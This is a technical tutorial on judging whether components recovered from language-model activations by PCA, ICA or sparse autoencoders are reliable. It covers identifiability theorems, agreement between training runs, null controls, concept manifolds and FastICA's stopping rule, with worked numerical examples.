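# How to Check Whether Components Found in Neural Network Activations Are Reliable

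## What a decomposition returns and what "reliable" can mean

A decomposition of a neural network's activations rewrites the vectors the network computes as sums of recurring parts. Researchers hope that each part corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word, a grammatical construction or a topic, and that the parts will show what the network represents internally, which its output alone doesn't reveal. The usual methods work without a list of things to look for, but they return parts from any data, even noise, so getting parts back is not evidence that the data contains real structure. The parts have to be checked separately, starting from what the methods return.

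### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

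$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is what that layer computed for the position. The vector at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and the idea that layers read from and write to a shared stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

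An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model with 12 layers, each activation has 768 numbers, so a million tokens at one layer give a table with a million rows and 768 columns. A table like this is the only input to a decomposition. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) built one for every layer of GPT-2 Small and of two larger models.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give two reasons not to interpret each coordinate separately. First, a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. Second, no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the network's weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. A concept represented in this space may therefore lie along any direction. The linear representation hypothesis is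 that concepts correspond to directions, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them. The superposition hypothesis adds that there are many more of these directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as unproven and list counterexamples to the first, including concepts that occupy a curved surface or several dimensions at once. A decomposition into directions assumes the first hypothesis, so it will express a curved structure as a set of straight pieces, and its output will not show that the original structure was curved.

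### Three ways to choose directions

The methods share a form. Each rebuilds an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \mu + \sum_j s_j\, w_j$$

where $\mu$ is a constant offset, usually the mean activation. Each term of the sum belongs to one component. The number $s_j$ is the component's score on this activation, and $w_j$ is its writing vector, which the score multiplies. To obtain the score one needs a second vector, the reading vector $r_j$. In the linear methods the score is $s_j = r_j \cdot (x-\mu)$: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up.

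Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses by variance. Its first direction is the unit vector along which the activations spread most,

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \operatorname{Var}(u \cdot x),$$

its second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Reading and writing vectors coincide. PCA is quick and has an exact solution, but a concept that matters on a few tokens contributes little variance, and nothing obliges the directions of interest to be perpendicular.

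Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal separation. In the standard illustration, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use to introduce the method, two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a mixture, and the task is to recover the two voices from the recordings alone. What makes this possible is the central limit theorem: a sum of independent signals tends to look more like a Gaussian bell curve than the signals do separately. A direction whose scores are as far from Gaussian as possible is therefore a good candidate for a single voice. The computation has three steps: subtract the mean; whiten, which means changing coordinates by a matrix $K$ so that the data have unit variance in every direction and no correlations; then apply the rotation $Q$ that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible. Altogether,

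$$s = QK(x-\mu).$$

The reading vectors are the rows of $R = QK$, and the writing vectors are the columns of the inverse of $R$, or of its pseudo-inverse if there are fewer components than dimensions. Scores can be positive or negative, and classical ICA finds at most as many components as the data have dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops that limit. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder,

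$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training adjusts its weights to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while only a few of the scores in $z$ differ from zero. Some versions add a penalty on the sum of the scores; others keep the $k$ largest and set the rest to zero. The function $\sigma$ makes the scores non-negative. A component's reading vector is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its writing vector its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dictionary can be very large: Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs with 16,384 components on one layer of GPT-2 and allowed 64 of them to be active on any token. ICA could have given 768 at most. The two methods are nevertheless relatives, and Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with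 Multi-Layer SAEs*, describe an SAE as ICA with a model of noise added.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation had only two numbers and a mean of zero, and that two independent sources produced it, the first by writing along $(2,2)$ and the second along $(3,1)$. (The numbers are those of a mixing example in Hyvärinen and Oja.) With scores of 2 and 1 the activation is

$$2\,(2,2) + 1\,(3,1) = (7,5).$$

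We can recover the scores from $(7,5)$ by inverting the matrix whose columns are the writing vectors. The rows of the inverse are the reading vectors, $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Their dot products with $(7,5)$ are $-\tfrac74 + \tfrac{15}{4} = 2$ and $\tfrac72 - \tfrac52 = 1$, which match the original scores.

The first component's reading and writing vectors point in different directions. Its reading vector is perpendicular to the writing vector of the *other* component, so that component does not affect its reading. The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u\cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It is only 0.45 between the first component's reading and writing vectors. The two vectors can also differ in direction in an SAE; *Stable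 and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sets aside components for which their cosine is 0.1 or less. Anyone who reports that "the same direction" came back therefore has to specify which of the two vectors they mean.

If both scores have unit variance, PCA instead returns a first direction of about $(0.86, 0.50)$, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in these data. This direction lies between the two writing vectors and blends the two sources, but its cosine similarities with the vectors are 0.97 and 0.98, which look like a near-perfect match with each. High cosine similarities are easy to get in two dimensions. The discussion of agreement between runs covers what counts as high in 768 dimensions.

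ICA separates what PCA blends because it uses more than the variance. The simplest measure of how far scores depart from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of one component on $n$ tokens, with mean $\bar{s}$,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

The fourth power weights rare large values heavily, and subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian a score of zero. A score that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others has an excess kurtosis of about 95, while a fair coin has −2. Mixing two independent scores of the first kind in equal parts and rescaling the result to unit variance halves the excess kurtosis. Turning a direction from a single source towards a blend therefore lowers the quantity that ICA raises.

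For example, Liu and Han found a component in GPT-2 Small with an excess kurtosis of 298 and labelled it "after". It scores −22.4 on that word in a sentence about going out to play after finishing homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changes the score at that position to −1.0. The minus sign is arbitrary because ICA does not distinguish a direction from its opposite.

### Six questions in one word

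Two of the works above use the word "stable" differently. Liu and Han call a component stable if it had stopped moving by the end of a single fit. Gerasimov and colleagues call a component stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of independently trained SAEs. A component can easily be stable in the first sense and not in the second. Here, "converged" means stable in the first sense, and "reproducible" means that a component reappears in independent fits. Together, these two properties cover only part of what a user may want to know about a component's reliability.

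A component is identifiable if the data determine everything about it except its order, sign and scale. Those three are always arbitrary, which does no harm. For example, doubling a writing vector and halving its score leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Often the data leave more than this undetermined. If the data are Gaussian, ICA fits equally well under every rotation after whitening. In a large dictionary whose writing vectors overlap, several different small sets of components can rebuild the same activation. Barez and colleagues therefore advise users to present SAE components as one valid approximate decomposition among others.

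*Has the fit finished?* ICA and SAE training both adjust components in small steps, stopping sometimes because the components have settled and sometimes because the step limit was reached. If a direction was still changing at the last step, its final value depends partly on when the fit stopped.

*Does the component return in another run?* Both methods start from random numbers, which a seed fixes. A component that depends on this starting point may disappear when only the seed changes. The disappearance alone does not show whether the data did not determine the component or the fit was incomplete, so it helps to settle the two earlier questions first.

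*Does the component reappear with other data, or with a different number of components?* Every fit depends on a text sample and a number of components that someone chose. When an SAE's dictionary grows, a component for the word "bank" may be replaced by one for investment banks and another for river banks. Neither version is wrong, but a claim about "the" component for banks depends on the dictionary size, which is not a property of the network.

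*Does it exceed what structureless data would give?* A procedure that searches hundreds of dimensions for unusual directions will find some by chance. A null control checks for this by running the same procedure on data, or on a network, known to lack the structure in question and comparing the results. This control is needed even when the components are easy to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, still received plausible automatic explanations.

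One meaning of "reliable" is that a component's label holds on new text. People usually choose the label by reading the component's top-activating tokens, those with the largest scores. A label that fits twenty of these extreme cases can fail on the next thousand ordinary ones, so Liu and Han treat their labels as working hypotheses. Replacing "after" with "when" was a small test of one such label.

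| Question | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Do the data determine the component? | Taking one of many equally good answers for the only one |
| Has the fit finished? | Interpreting a direction that was still moving |
| Does it return in another run? | Taking an effect of the random start for a property of the activations |
| Does it return on other data or with another number of components? | Taking a peculiarity of the sample or of a setting for a property of the network |
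| Does it exceed what structureless data give? | Taking what the procedure yields on anything for a discovery |
| Does its label hold on new text? | Taking a description of a few extreme examples for the component's meaning |

Whether the network uses the component is a separate question. To answer it, one has to change the component's score while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

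A component can pass some reliability checks and fail others, as an invented example shows. A researcher fits ICA to a million activations of GPT-2 Small, taken from web pages. The top-activating tokens of component 212 all come from passages about warranties and liability, so she labels it "legal language". The component converged well before the end of the fit. Nearby rotations all give scores closer to a Gaussian, so the data determine its direction closely. Twenty more runs with new seeds all recover it, with cosine similarities above 0.98. Its excess kurtosis is 140, whereas components fitted the same way to Gaussian noise of the same size never exceed 1. But when she fits ICA to a second million activations from other pages, no component resembles it. She discovers that the first sample contained dozens of copies of one software licence. The label is also wrong, because the component's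 score stays near zero on contracts and court judgments that were not in the sample.

The twenty runs could not have exposed the problem, because they all used the same sample, with the same copies of the licence. Repeating the analysis with different seeds tests the algorithm's random choices but not the choice of text. The null control did not expose the problem either, because dozens of copies of a licence are real structure that Gaussian noise lacks.

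Conversely, a component can respond consistently on new text but fail to reappear when training is repeated. Suppose an SAE component responds to years in the 1990s on every new text tested. A second training run instead produces one component for the early 1990s and another for the late 1990s, neither similar enough to the original to count as a match. The first component can still be used to detect dates in that decade, but these two runs don't support the claim that the network has a single unit for the 1990s.

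## When the data determine the components

When two training runs produce different components for the 1990s, more training may fix a bad fit, but it cannot show which components are right if the activations don't determine them. For ICA, mathematicians know exactly when the activations determine the components.

### The uniqueness theorem for ICA

With the mean subtracted, ICA assumes that the data arose as

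$$x = As,$$

where the columns of $A$ are the writing vectors and the entries of $s$ are the scores of independent sources. Independence is much stronger than absence of correlation: knowing one score must leave the whole distribution of every other score unchanged. The model is identifiable if every other pair $B, r$ with independent scores and the same distribution of $x$ has the columns of $A$, up to order, sign and scale.

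*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proves the classical result that, when there are as many sources as dimensions and $A$ is invertible, the model is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian (as stated in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal, 2024). If another solution mixes the sources, some source contributes to two of that solution's scores. Those scores must be independent, so the shared source must be Gaussian. But if it is the only Gaussian source, sharing it makes the two scores correlated, which contradicts their independence.

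For two sources with smooth densities a short calculation gives the same answer. It uses a fact on which *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* builds a direct proof: scores are independent only if the mixed second derivatives of their log density vanish everywhere. Write $h_1(s_1)$ and $h_2(s_2)$ for the second derivatives of the two sources' log densities. After whitening, only a rotation is left to choose, and turning the axes by an angle $t$ produces the mixed derivative

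$$\sin t \cos t\,\bigl(h_2(s_2) - h_1(s_1)\bigr),$$

up to sign. Unless $t$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, this vanishes everywhere only if $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and that is a Gaussian.

Whitened Gaussian data are the worst case for identifying components. Their density is proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|^2/2)$, which depends only on the length of $z$. Rotating $z$ does not change its length, so the data cannot determine one rotation, however many tokens are collected.

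If several sources are Gaussian, the data still determine the writing vectors of the non-Gaussian ones. An ICA fit with 768 components may therefore contain some that the data determine and others that are arbitrary axes for the Gaussian part, so each component has to be checked separately.

### How sharply a finite sample determines a direction

Comon's theorem concerns the full distribution, which amounts to unlimited data. With a finite sample it matters how much worse a wrong direction looks than the right one. Take two independent sources with unit variance and excess kurtosis $k_1$ and $k_2$, and read the data along a direction at angle $t$ from the first source, so that the score is $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$. The fourth moment of $s_i$ is $k_i + 3$. Expanding $y^4$ and taking averages leaves

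$$(k_1+3)\cos^4 t + 6\cos^2 t\,\sin^2 t + (k_2+3)\sin^4 t.$$

The terms without a $k$ add up to $3(\cos^2 t+\sin^2 t)^2 = 3$, and subtracting 3 gives

$$\kappa(t) = k_1\cos^4 t + k_2\sin^4 t.$$

| Angle from the first source | Two sources of kurtosis 6 | Two sources of kurtosis 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.00 | 0.100 |
| 15° | 5.25 | 0.088 |
| 30° | 3.75 | 0.063 |
| 45° | 3.00 | 0.050 |

Both columns peak at the correct angle, so both pairs are identifiable. But the excess kurtosis of $n$ independent draws from a Gaussian has a standard error of about $\sqrt{24/n}$, or 0.049 at $n = 10{,}000$. For the weak sources, the difference between the best and worst angles is about one standard error, so chance can easily put the sample's peak at the wrong angle. Heavy tails make the estimate noisier for the strong sources. If they follow an exponential distribution, the standard error at this sample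 size is about 0.9, but the difference to detect is 3.

A million independent draws would shrink the error for the weak pair to 0.005, which is enough. A million tokens of running text would leave a larger error, because neighbouring activations resemble each other. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied two language models using windows of up to 100 tokens, and found that up to about 80 per cent of an activation's variance lay in directions already present in the preceding activations.

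The same formula suggests a quick check, which is to rotate two fitted components together by 45 degrees in their plane, in whitened coordinates, and measure how much the excess kurtosis falls. If it hardly falls, the data do little to determine where the axes lie in that plane, however precisely the algorithm reports them.

### What ICA algorithms respond to

A source can be non-Gaussian and still have an excess kurtosis of zero. Comon's theorem still applies, but an algorithm that measures only kurtosis has no maximum to find for that source. A dispute in brain imaging, where researchers use ICA to split recordings of brain activity into spatial maps, centred on cases close to this one.

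Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, claimed that the two most popular algorithms, InfoMax and FastICA, do well on fMRI recordings because the maps are sparse. They simulated pairs of maps, each a grid of 100 by 100 points with a rectangle of activity on a noisy background. The two maps are independent when the rectangles overlap exactly as much as expected by chance, so rectangles covering 15 and 20 per cent of the grid must share 3 per cent of it. For one choice of activity levels, both algorithms failed to separate the independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, which made the maps dependent. When the rectangles covered only 4 and 5 per cent of the grid, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap. In scans of three people watching flashing wedges, the algorithms' success also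 depended more on how small a part of the analysed region was active than on independence.

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied by computing the excess kurtosis of the simulated maps. It was 0.26 and 0.09 for the medium rectangles and below 0.08 for rectangles covering half the grid, so these sources were nearly Gaussian by the measure FastICA used. The distributions also had two peaks, which did not suit InfoMax as Daubechies and colleagues had set it up. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues then simulated independent sources with a rectangle so large that hardly any background remained. The excess kurtosis rose to 5.6, and both algorithms separated the sources almost perfectly, although the maps were far from sparse. A more flexible ICA algorithm worked for all four rectangle sizes.

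Kurtosis explains the simulated failures better than sparsity does, but the reply does not answer the whole criticism. A map that is active nearly everywhere still has rare exceptional values, namely its background points, and Calhoun and colleagues note that a signal's sparsity depends on which value is taken as zero. They also regard it as long known that the algorithms can separate dependent maps. For neural activations, this means that FastICA, run with a kurtosis-like measure, tends to return directions with rare large scores, and finding such directions is not evidence that their scores are independent. Anyone who needs independence has to test for it, for example by checking whether one component's distribution changes on the tokens where another is active.

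### When the assumptions are false

Text will often fail the test. A component for legal vocabulary and one for archaic connectives such as "hereinafter" are active in the same documents, so no choice of $A$ will make their scores independent. The uniqueness theorem then does not apply.

ICA returns the directions that score highest on its objective. These may be well determined, but whether they are unique depends on the shape of the objective for the particular data, so it has to be checked. In *ICASSO*, a paper on software for judging the reliability of ICA, Himberg and Hyvärinen point out that real data never follow the model exactly, so the objective may have many equally good local optima. In that case, they write, the components are not well defined. They distinguish this from a problem with the run, where the algorithm gets stuck at an optimum much worse than the best one.

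An ordinary fit makes matters worse by pooling activations from all positions in a text. Two features that both become more common late in a text will look dependent in the pooled data, even if they are independent at each position. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position and found that the number grew steadily through the text. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data that they had built to have the same statistics at every position.

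### More components than dimensions

In ICA, the writing vectors can be identifiable even when there are more of them than dimensions. If no source is Gaussian, they are identifiable as long as no two of them lie on the same line. Wang and Seigal settled the case with one Gaussian source, which is the natural way to include noise. For almost every choice of writing vectors in $d$ dimensions, the model is identifiable with up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources, which is 294,528 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. Their counterexample to identifiability has three sources in two dimensions, with writing vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, where the last source is Gaussian. Replacing $(1,1)$ with $(1,2)$ and adjusting the Gaussian noise in the other sources gives exactly the same data.

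These results still require independent sources, and they recover only the writing vectors. With more sources than dimensions, no linear reading recovers the scores. Sparse coding, the older theory behind SAEs, replaces independence by the assumption that at most $k$ scores differ from zero on any activation. It needs a condition on the dictionary $D$, the matrix of writing vectors. Its spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, and if

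$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2k,$$

then, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, no activation has two different codes with at most $k$ active components. The reason is short: the difference of two such codes would be a combination of at most $2k$ columns that adds up to zero.

A random dictionary in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769, so codes with up to 384 active components would be unique. A trained dictionary may have a much smaller spark. For example, if it holds a broad component and two narrower ones, the broad component's writing vector may be the sum of the other two, which makes the spark at most 3. An activation equal to the broad vector then has one code with a single active component and another with two, so uniqueness fails at $k = 2$.

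The spark condition determines the codes once the dictionary is known. Recovering the dictionary as well requires varied data. When $k = 1$, every activation is a multiple of a single writing vector, so the data lie on lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data must have one vector along each line. When $k = 2$, the data lie in planes, one for each pair of components. The plane for components 1 and 2 meets the plane for components 1 and 3 in a line, and the writing vector of component 1 lies along that line. If component 1 never occurs without component 2, only the first of these planes appears, and the data may not determine the vector's direction within it.

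*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves the general theorem. If $m$ writing vectors satisfy the spark condition, there is a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes whose activations have no other $k$-sparse explanation with $m$ vectors. With randomly drawn codes, $k+1$ for each possible set of $k$ active components are enough, with probability one. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and shows that the dictionary and codes are unique up to an error that depends on the noise.

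For 16 components with 3 active, the random version of the theorem requires $4 \times 560 = 2{,}240$ samples. For the SAEs with 16,384 components and 64 active that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, it requires about $10^{182}$. These numbers are sufficient, and far fewer samples may be enough, but no training set is large enough for the theorem to apply to SAEs of this size.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) worked out what the theorem requires of a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest scores. The codes are exactly sparse by design. The reconstruction error must be close to zero, and encoding a decoded sparse code must return roughly the same code. Both conditions can be measured. Nobody can verify the last condition, that the data contain the required variety of codes, because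 the true codes are unknown. The researchers therefore treat agreement between runs on real activations as evidence of consistency and do not claim to prove identifiability.

They also tested the theory on artificial data, measuring recovery by the average cosine similarity between matched vectors. With 16 true writing vectors in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time, and a dictionary of the right size, TopK SAEs reached 0.97, while SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty reached 0.63. In another setting, the SAE had 160 components for 80 true ones. Recovery was still 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. The runs disagreed even though every dictionary was good, because the extra components allowed several learned vectors to represent one true vector equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

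### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

All these theorems assume that each source has one writing vector. Suppose instead that a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, that each day is equally frequent, and that one token in a hundred names a day. The excess kurtosis of the scores is then about 147 in every direction in the plane of the circle. Kurtosis therefore can't single out an axis, even though such a high value would suggest a sharply defined component. The axes can again be rotated freely within the plane, although the data are not Gaussian. Scores along two perpendicular axes are not independent, because a point's position along one limits where it can lie along the other.

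Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves of this kind for days, ages, temperatures and colours in layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue.) When they moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens towards the centre of the "Thursday" tokens, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

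An SAE can represent such a shape in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues define subspace capture as a small fixed group of components, no more than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, rebuilding every point on the shape to within a stated error. They prove that an ideal sparse decoder achieves this if, among other things, the group spans the right subspace and every pair of writing vectors in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, where $k$ is the dimension of the subspace. For a plane, the limit is one third, and any two vectors in the plane between about 71 and 90 degrees apart meet it. Even perfect capture therefore doesn't determine the individual directions.

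The alternative is tiling, in which each component covers a stretch of the curve. For the days of the week, this could give a definite answer of one component per day, because there are only seven points to cover. But colours and temperatures vary continuously, so the tiles can begin anywhere. In a related result, Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE with low error can use no more active components at a point than the shape has dimensions there, then some neighbouring points must get different codes.

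The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama, of five designs, fell in between. Reconstructing a shape well took many more components than the shape had dimensions, and those components overlapped. For the calendar years, most of the SAEs had some components that responded to a particular final digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that represented the decade. The researchers suggest that training runs disagree partly because different starting points may lead to different but equally valid bases or tilings. This is a plausible inference from how SAEs divide a curve, but testing it requires repeated training. One such test, a synthetic experiment with low-rank structure, belongs with the evidence on retraining.

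### Recovering a subspace

If the data determine a plane but not its axes, a fair comparison of two runs has to compare planes. Principal angles do this. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace, put them in the columns of $U$ and $V$, and compute the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $U^\top V$. The principal angles are

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i.$$

The smallest principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Each further angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

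Suppose one run returns the directions $e_1$ and $e_2$, two perpendicular unit vectors, and another returns $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_2-e_1)/\sqrt2$. No direction from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a direction from the other, so a component-by-component comparison would find no matches. But both principal angles are zero, because the runs found the same plane. If the second run had instead returned $e_1$ and a direction $e_3$ perpendicular to both $e_1$ and $e_2$, the angles would have been 0 and 90 degrees, because the runs would have shared only one direction.

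Recovering a subspace is a weaker claim than recovering individual components, and it gets weaker as the subspace grows. For two unrelated $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average $k/d$. In 768 dimensions, this average is 0.003 for planes and 0.5 for 384-dimensional subspaces. Two ICA fits with 768 components each would both span the whole space, so their subspaces would agree perfectly regardless of which components they found. Any claim of subspace recovery should therefore include the subspace's dimension and a rule for choosing the group of components that does not depend on how well the two runs match.

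### "Not unique, so not real"

A sceptic can turn non-uniqueness into an argument against the components themselves.

1. Several decompositions rebuild the activations equally well.
2. These decompositions contain different components.
3. Only the fit to the activations could show which decomposition is right.
4. A component that appears in some equally good decompositions and not in others is no part of what the network represents.

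It would follow that the components are artefacts of the method.

Whether the decompositions fit equally well has to be measured. One run may have stopped at a clearly worse optimum, or the sample may be too small to tell two near-Gaussian directions apart, in which case more data would distinguish them. SAEs also reconstruct the activations imperfectly. Bhalla and colleagues analysed SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, and two of those could leave out different parts of the activations.

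Different components can represent the same finding. For example, two pairs of axes can span the same plane even if their individual vectors differ. That difference is a reason to doubt the particular axes, but not the plane.

The weakest premise is that fit to the activations is the only evidence. The network's weights are also evidence, because they make later layers respond to some directions and not others. Even if the activations in a plane look the same from every angle, the next layer may use only one direction in it. That would be a reason to count that direction as a component, and no decomposition of the activations could provide it. Interventions can reveal which direction the next layer uses, but they may also favour neither side's candidates. For example, the steering between Wednesday and Thursday supports a curve, which no dictionary has as a component.

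A component that is absent from some good decompositions may still be part of what the network represents. The component for banks and the two narrower ones that replace it in a larger dictionary can all track something the network distinguishes. A sceptic may object that almost any pattern in the text would then count as real. This is a strong objection to claiming that the network has a unit for banks on the evidence of a single SAE. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that the network's activations distinguish the two kinds of bank, which can be tested without deciding how many components there are.

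A method can return a unique answer without recovering the original sources. PCA's answer is unique whenever the variances along its directions differ. In the two-dimensional example of mixed sources, PCA returned a blend of the two, and it would have returned the same blend on every run.

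## Whether the fit has finished

Even when the data determine a component, the program may stop before finding it. ICA programs use a rule to decide when to stop, and a paper that says a fit "converged" usually means that the fit satisfied this rule. How strongly this suggests that the fit has finished depends on what the rule measures. FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and Han used for ICA Lens, is the clearest example.

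### One iteration of FastICA

FastICA starts with whitened activations $z$ and a random rotation $Q$. The rows $q_j$ of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each component. The parallel version of the algorithm updates all the rows at once.

An iteration begins by updating each row to

$$q_j^+ = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[g(q_j\cdot z)\,z\bigr] - \operatorname{mean}\bigl[g'(q_j\cdot z)\bigr]\,q_j.$$

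The means are over all tokens, $g$ is usually the hyperbolic tangent, and $g'$ is its slope. The first term is an average of the activations, with more weight on tokens with large scores. The two terms would be equal on Gaussian data, so the difference between them arises because the data isn't Gaussian.

After the update the rows are no longer perpendicular, and several of them may be heading for the same source. FastICA corrects this by re-orthogonalising:

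$$Q^{\text{new}} = (Q^+Q^{+\top})^{-1/2}\,Q^+.$$

This makes the rows perpendicular unit vectors again without giving any row priority over the others.

Finally, the algorithm compares each row with its value one iteration earlier. Liu and Han call the result LIM:

$$\mathrm{LIM}_j = \Bigl|\,\bigl|q_j^{\text{new}}\cdot q_j^{\text{old}}\bigr| - 1\,\Bigr|.$$

LIM is zero if the row has kept its direction or reversed it exactly. The inner absolute value is needed because, with the hyperbolic tangent, a heavy-tailed component changes sign at every iteration even after it has settled.

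The formula matches the code in *_fastica.py*, from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn. By default, the code takes the largest LIM and stops when it falls below 0.0001, or after 200 iterations. *Package 'fastICA'*, by Marchini, Heaton and Ripley, uses the same two defaults in the statistics language R. If the code reaches 200 iterations first, scikit-learn still returns the components, with a warning and advice to increase the tolerance or the number of iterations. However, increasing the tolerance only removes the warning without improving the components. The same file has a version that finds components one at a time, which gives no warning in release 1.2.1.

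A small example shows how quickly the algorithm can work. Take two independent sources with the same excess kurtosis $k$, and use the kurtosis version of the update, in which $g(y) = y^3$. If a row points at an angle $t$ from the first source, its coordinates are $(\cos t, \sin t)$. With unlimited data the update turns them into $k\,(\cos^3 t, \sin^3 t)$, so that

$$\tan t_{\text{new}} = \tan^3 t.$$

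| Iteration | Angle from the source | LIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30° | |
| 1 | 10.9° | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.41° | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.00002° | 0.00003 |

The rule stops this fit after the third iteration, when almost no error is left. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010) states that FastICA has this cubic convergence when the data follow the ICA model and the sample size tends to infinity.

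The kurtosis $k$ no longer appears in the formula for the angle, so two sources with an excess kurtosis of 0.1 converge in as few iterations as two with an excess kurtosis of 6. But 10,000 tokens barely determine the first pair, so fast convergence doesn't show that the data determine a component well.

### How far a small LIM leaves to go

If a row turns by an angle $\theta$ in one iteration, its LIM is $1-\cos\theta$. The usual threshold of 0.0001 corresponds to a turn of 0.81 degrees. The rule limits the size of the last step, but the remaining distance depends on how quickly the steps are shrinking.

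Suppose that every turn goes the same way and is $r$ times as large as the one before. After a turn of $\theta$, the remaining turns add up to

$$\theta\,(r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots) = \theta\,\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

A component that has just met the threshold still has 0.8 degrees left to turn if $r = 0.5$, and 7.3 degrees if $r = 0.9$. Real activations don't follow the ICA model exactly, so FastICA loses the cubic convergence of the example and can slow to rates like these.

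The last few iterations give an estimate of the ratio $r$. For small angles LIM is about $\theta^2/2$, so $r$ is about the square root of the factor by which LIM shrinks at each iteration. If LIM falls to 0.81 of its previous value each time, $r$ is 0.9. This estimate requires saving each component's LIM at every iteration, which scikit-learn does not do.

LIM also measures angles in whitened coordinates, and these angles can differ greatly from those in activation space. For example, activations in two dimensions might have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A row that points along the narrow dimension then has a writing vector that points the same way. If the row turns by 0.81 degrees, undoing the whitening multiplies the sideways part by ten, and the writing vector turns by 8 degrees. A reading vector can turn by as much when the row points along the wide dimension. Anyone who wants to compare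 directions in activation space should measure the last turn there too.

### Stopping in the wrong place

In the two-source example, a row that starts at exactly 45 degrees never moves, because $\tan 45^\circ = 1$ and the cube of 1 is 1. Its LIM is zero, even though it is an equal blend of the sources, with half the excess kurtosis of either. A row that starts at 44.9 degrees moves away slowly at first. Its first turn is 0.2 degrees, which gives a LIM of 0.000006, so the usual rule stops the fit at 44.7 degrees. Six more iterations would have taken it to within 0.03 degrees of the source.

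With more than two components, a point like this is a saddle point, because turning within the plane of the two blended sources raises the total kurtosis, while turning towards a third source lowers it. According to *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast*, FastICA slows down or fails near saddle points, particularly with small samples, and earlier work had proposed a simple check for them.

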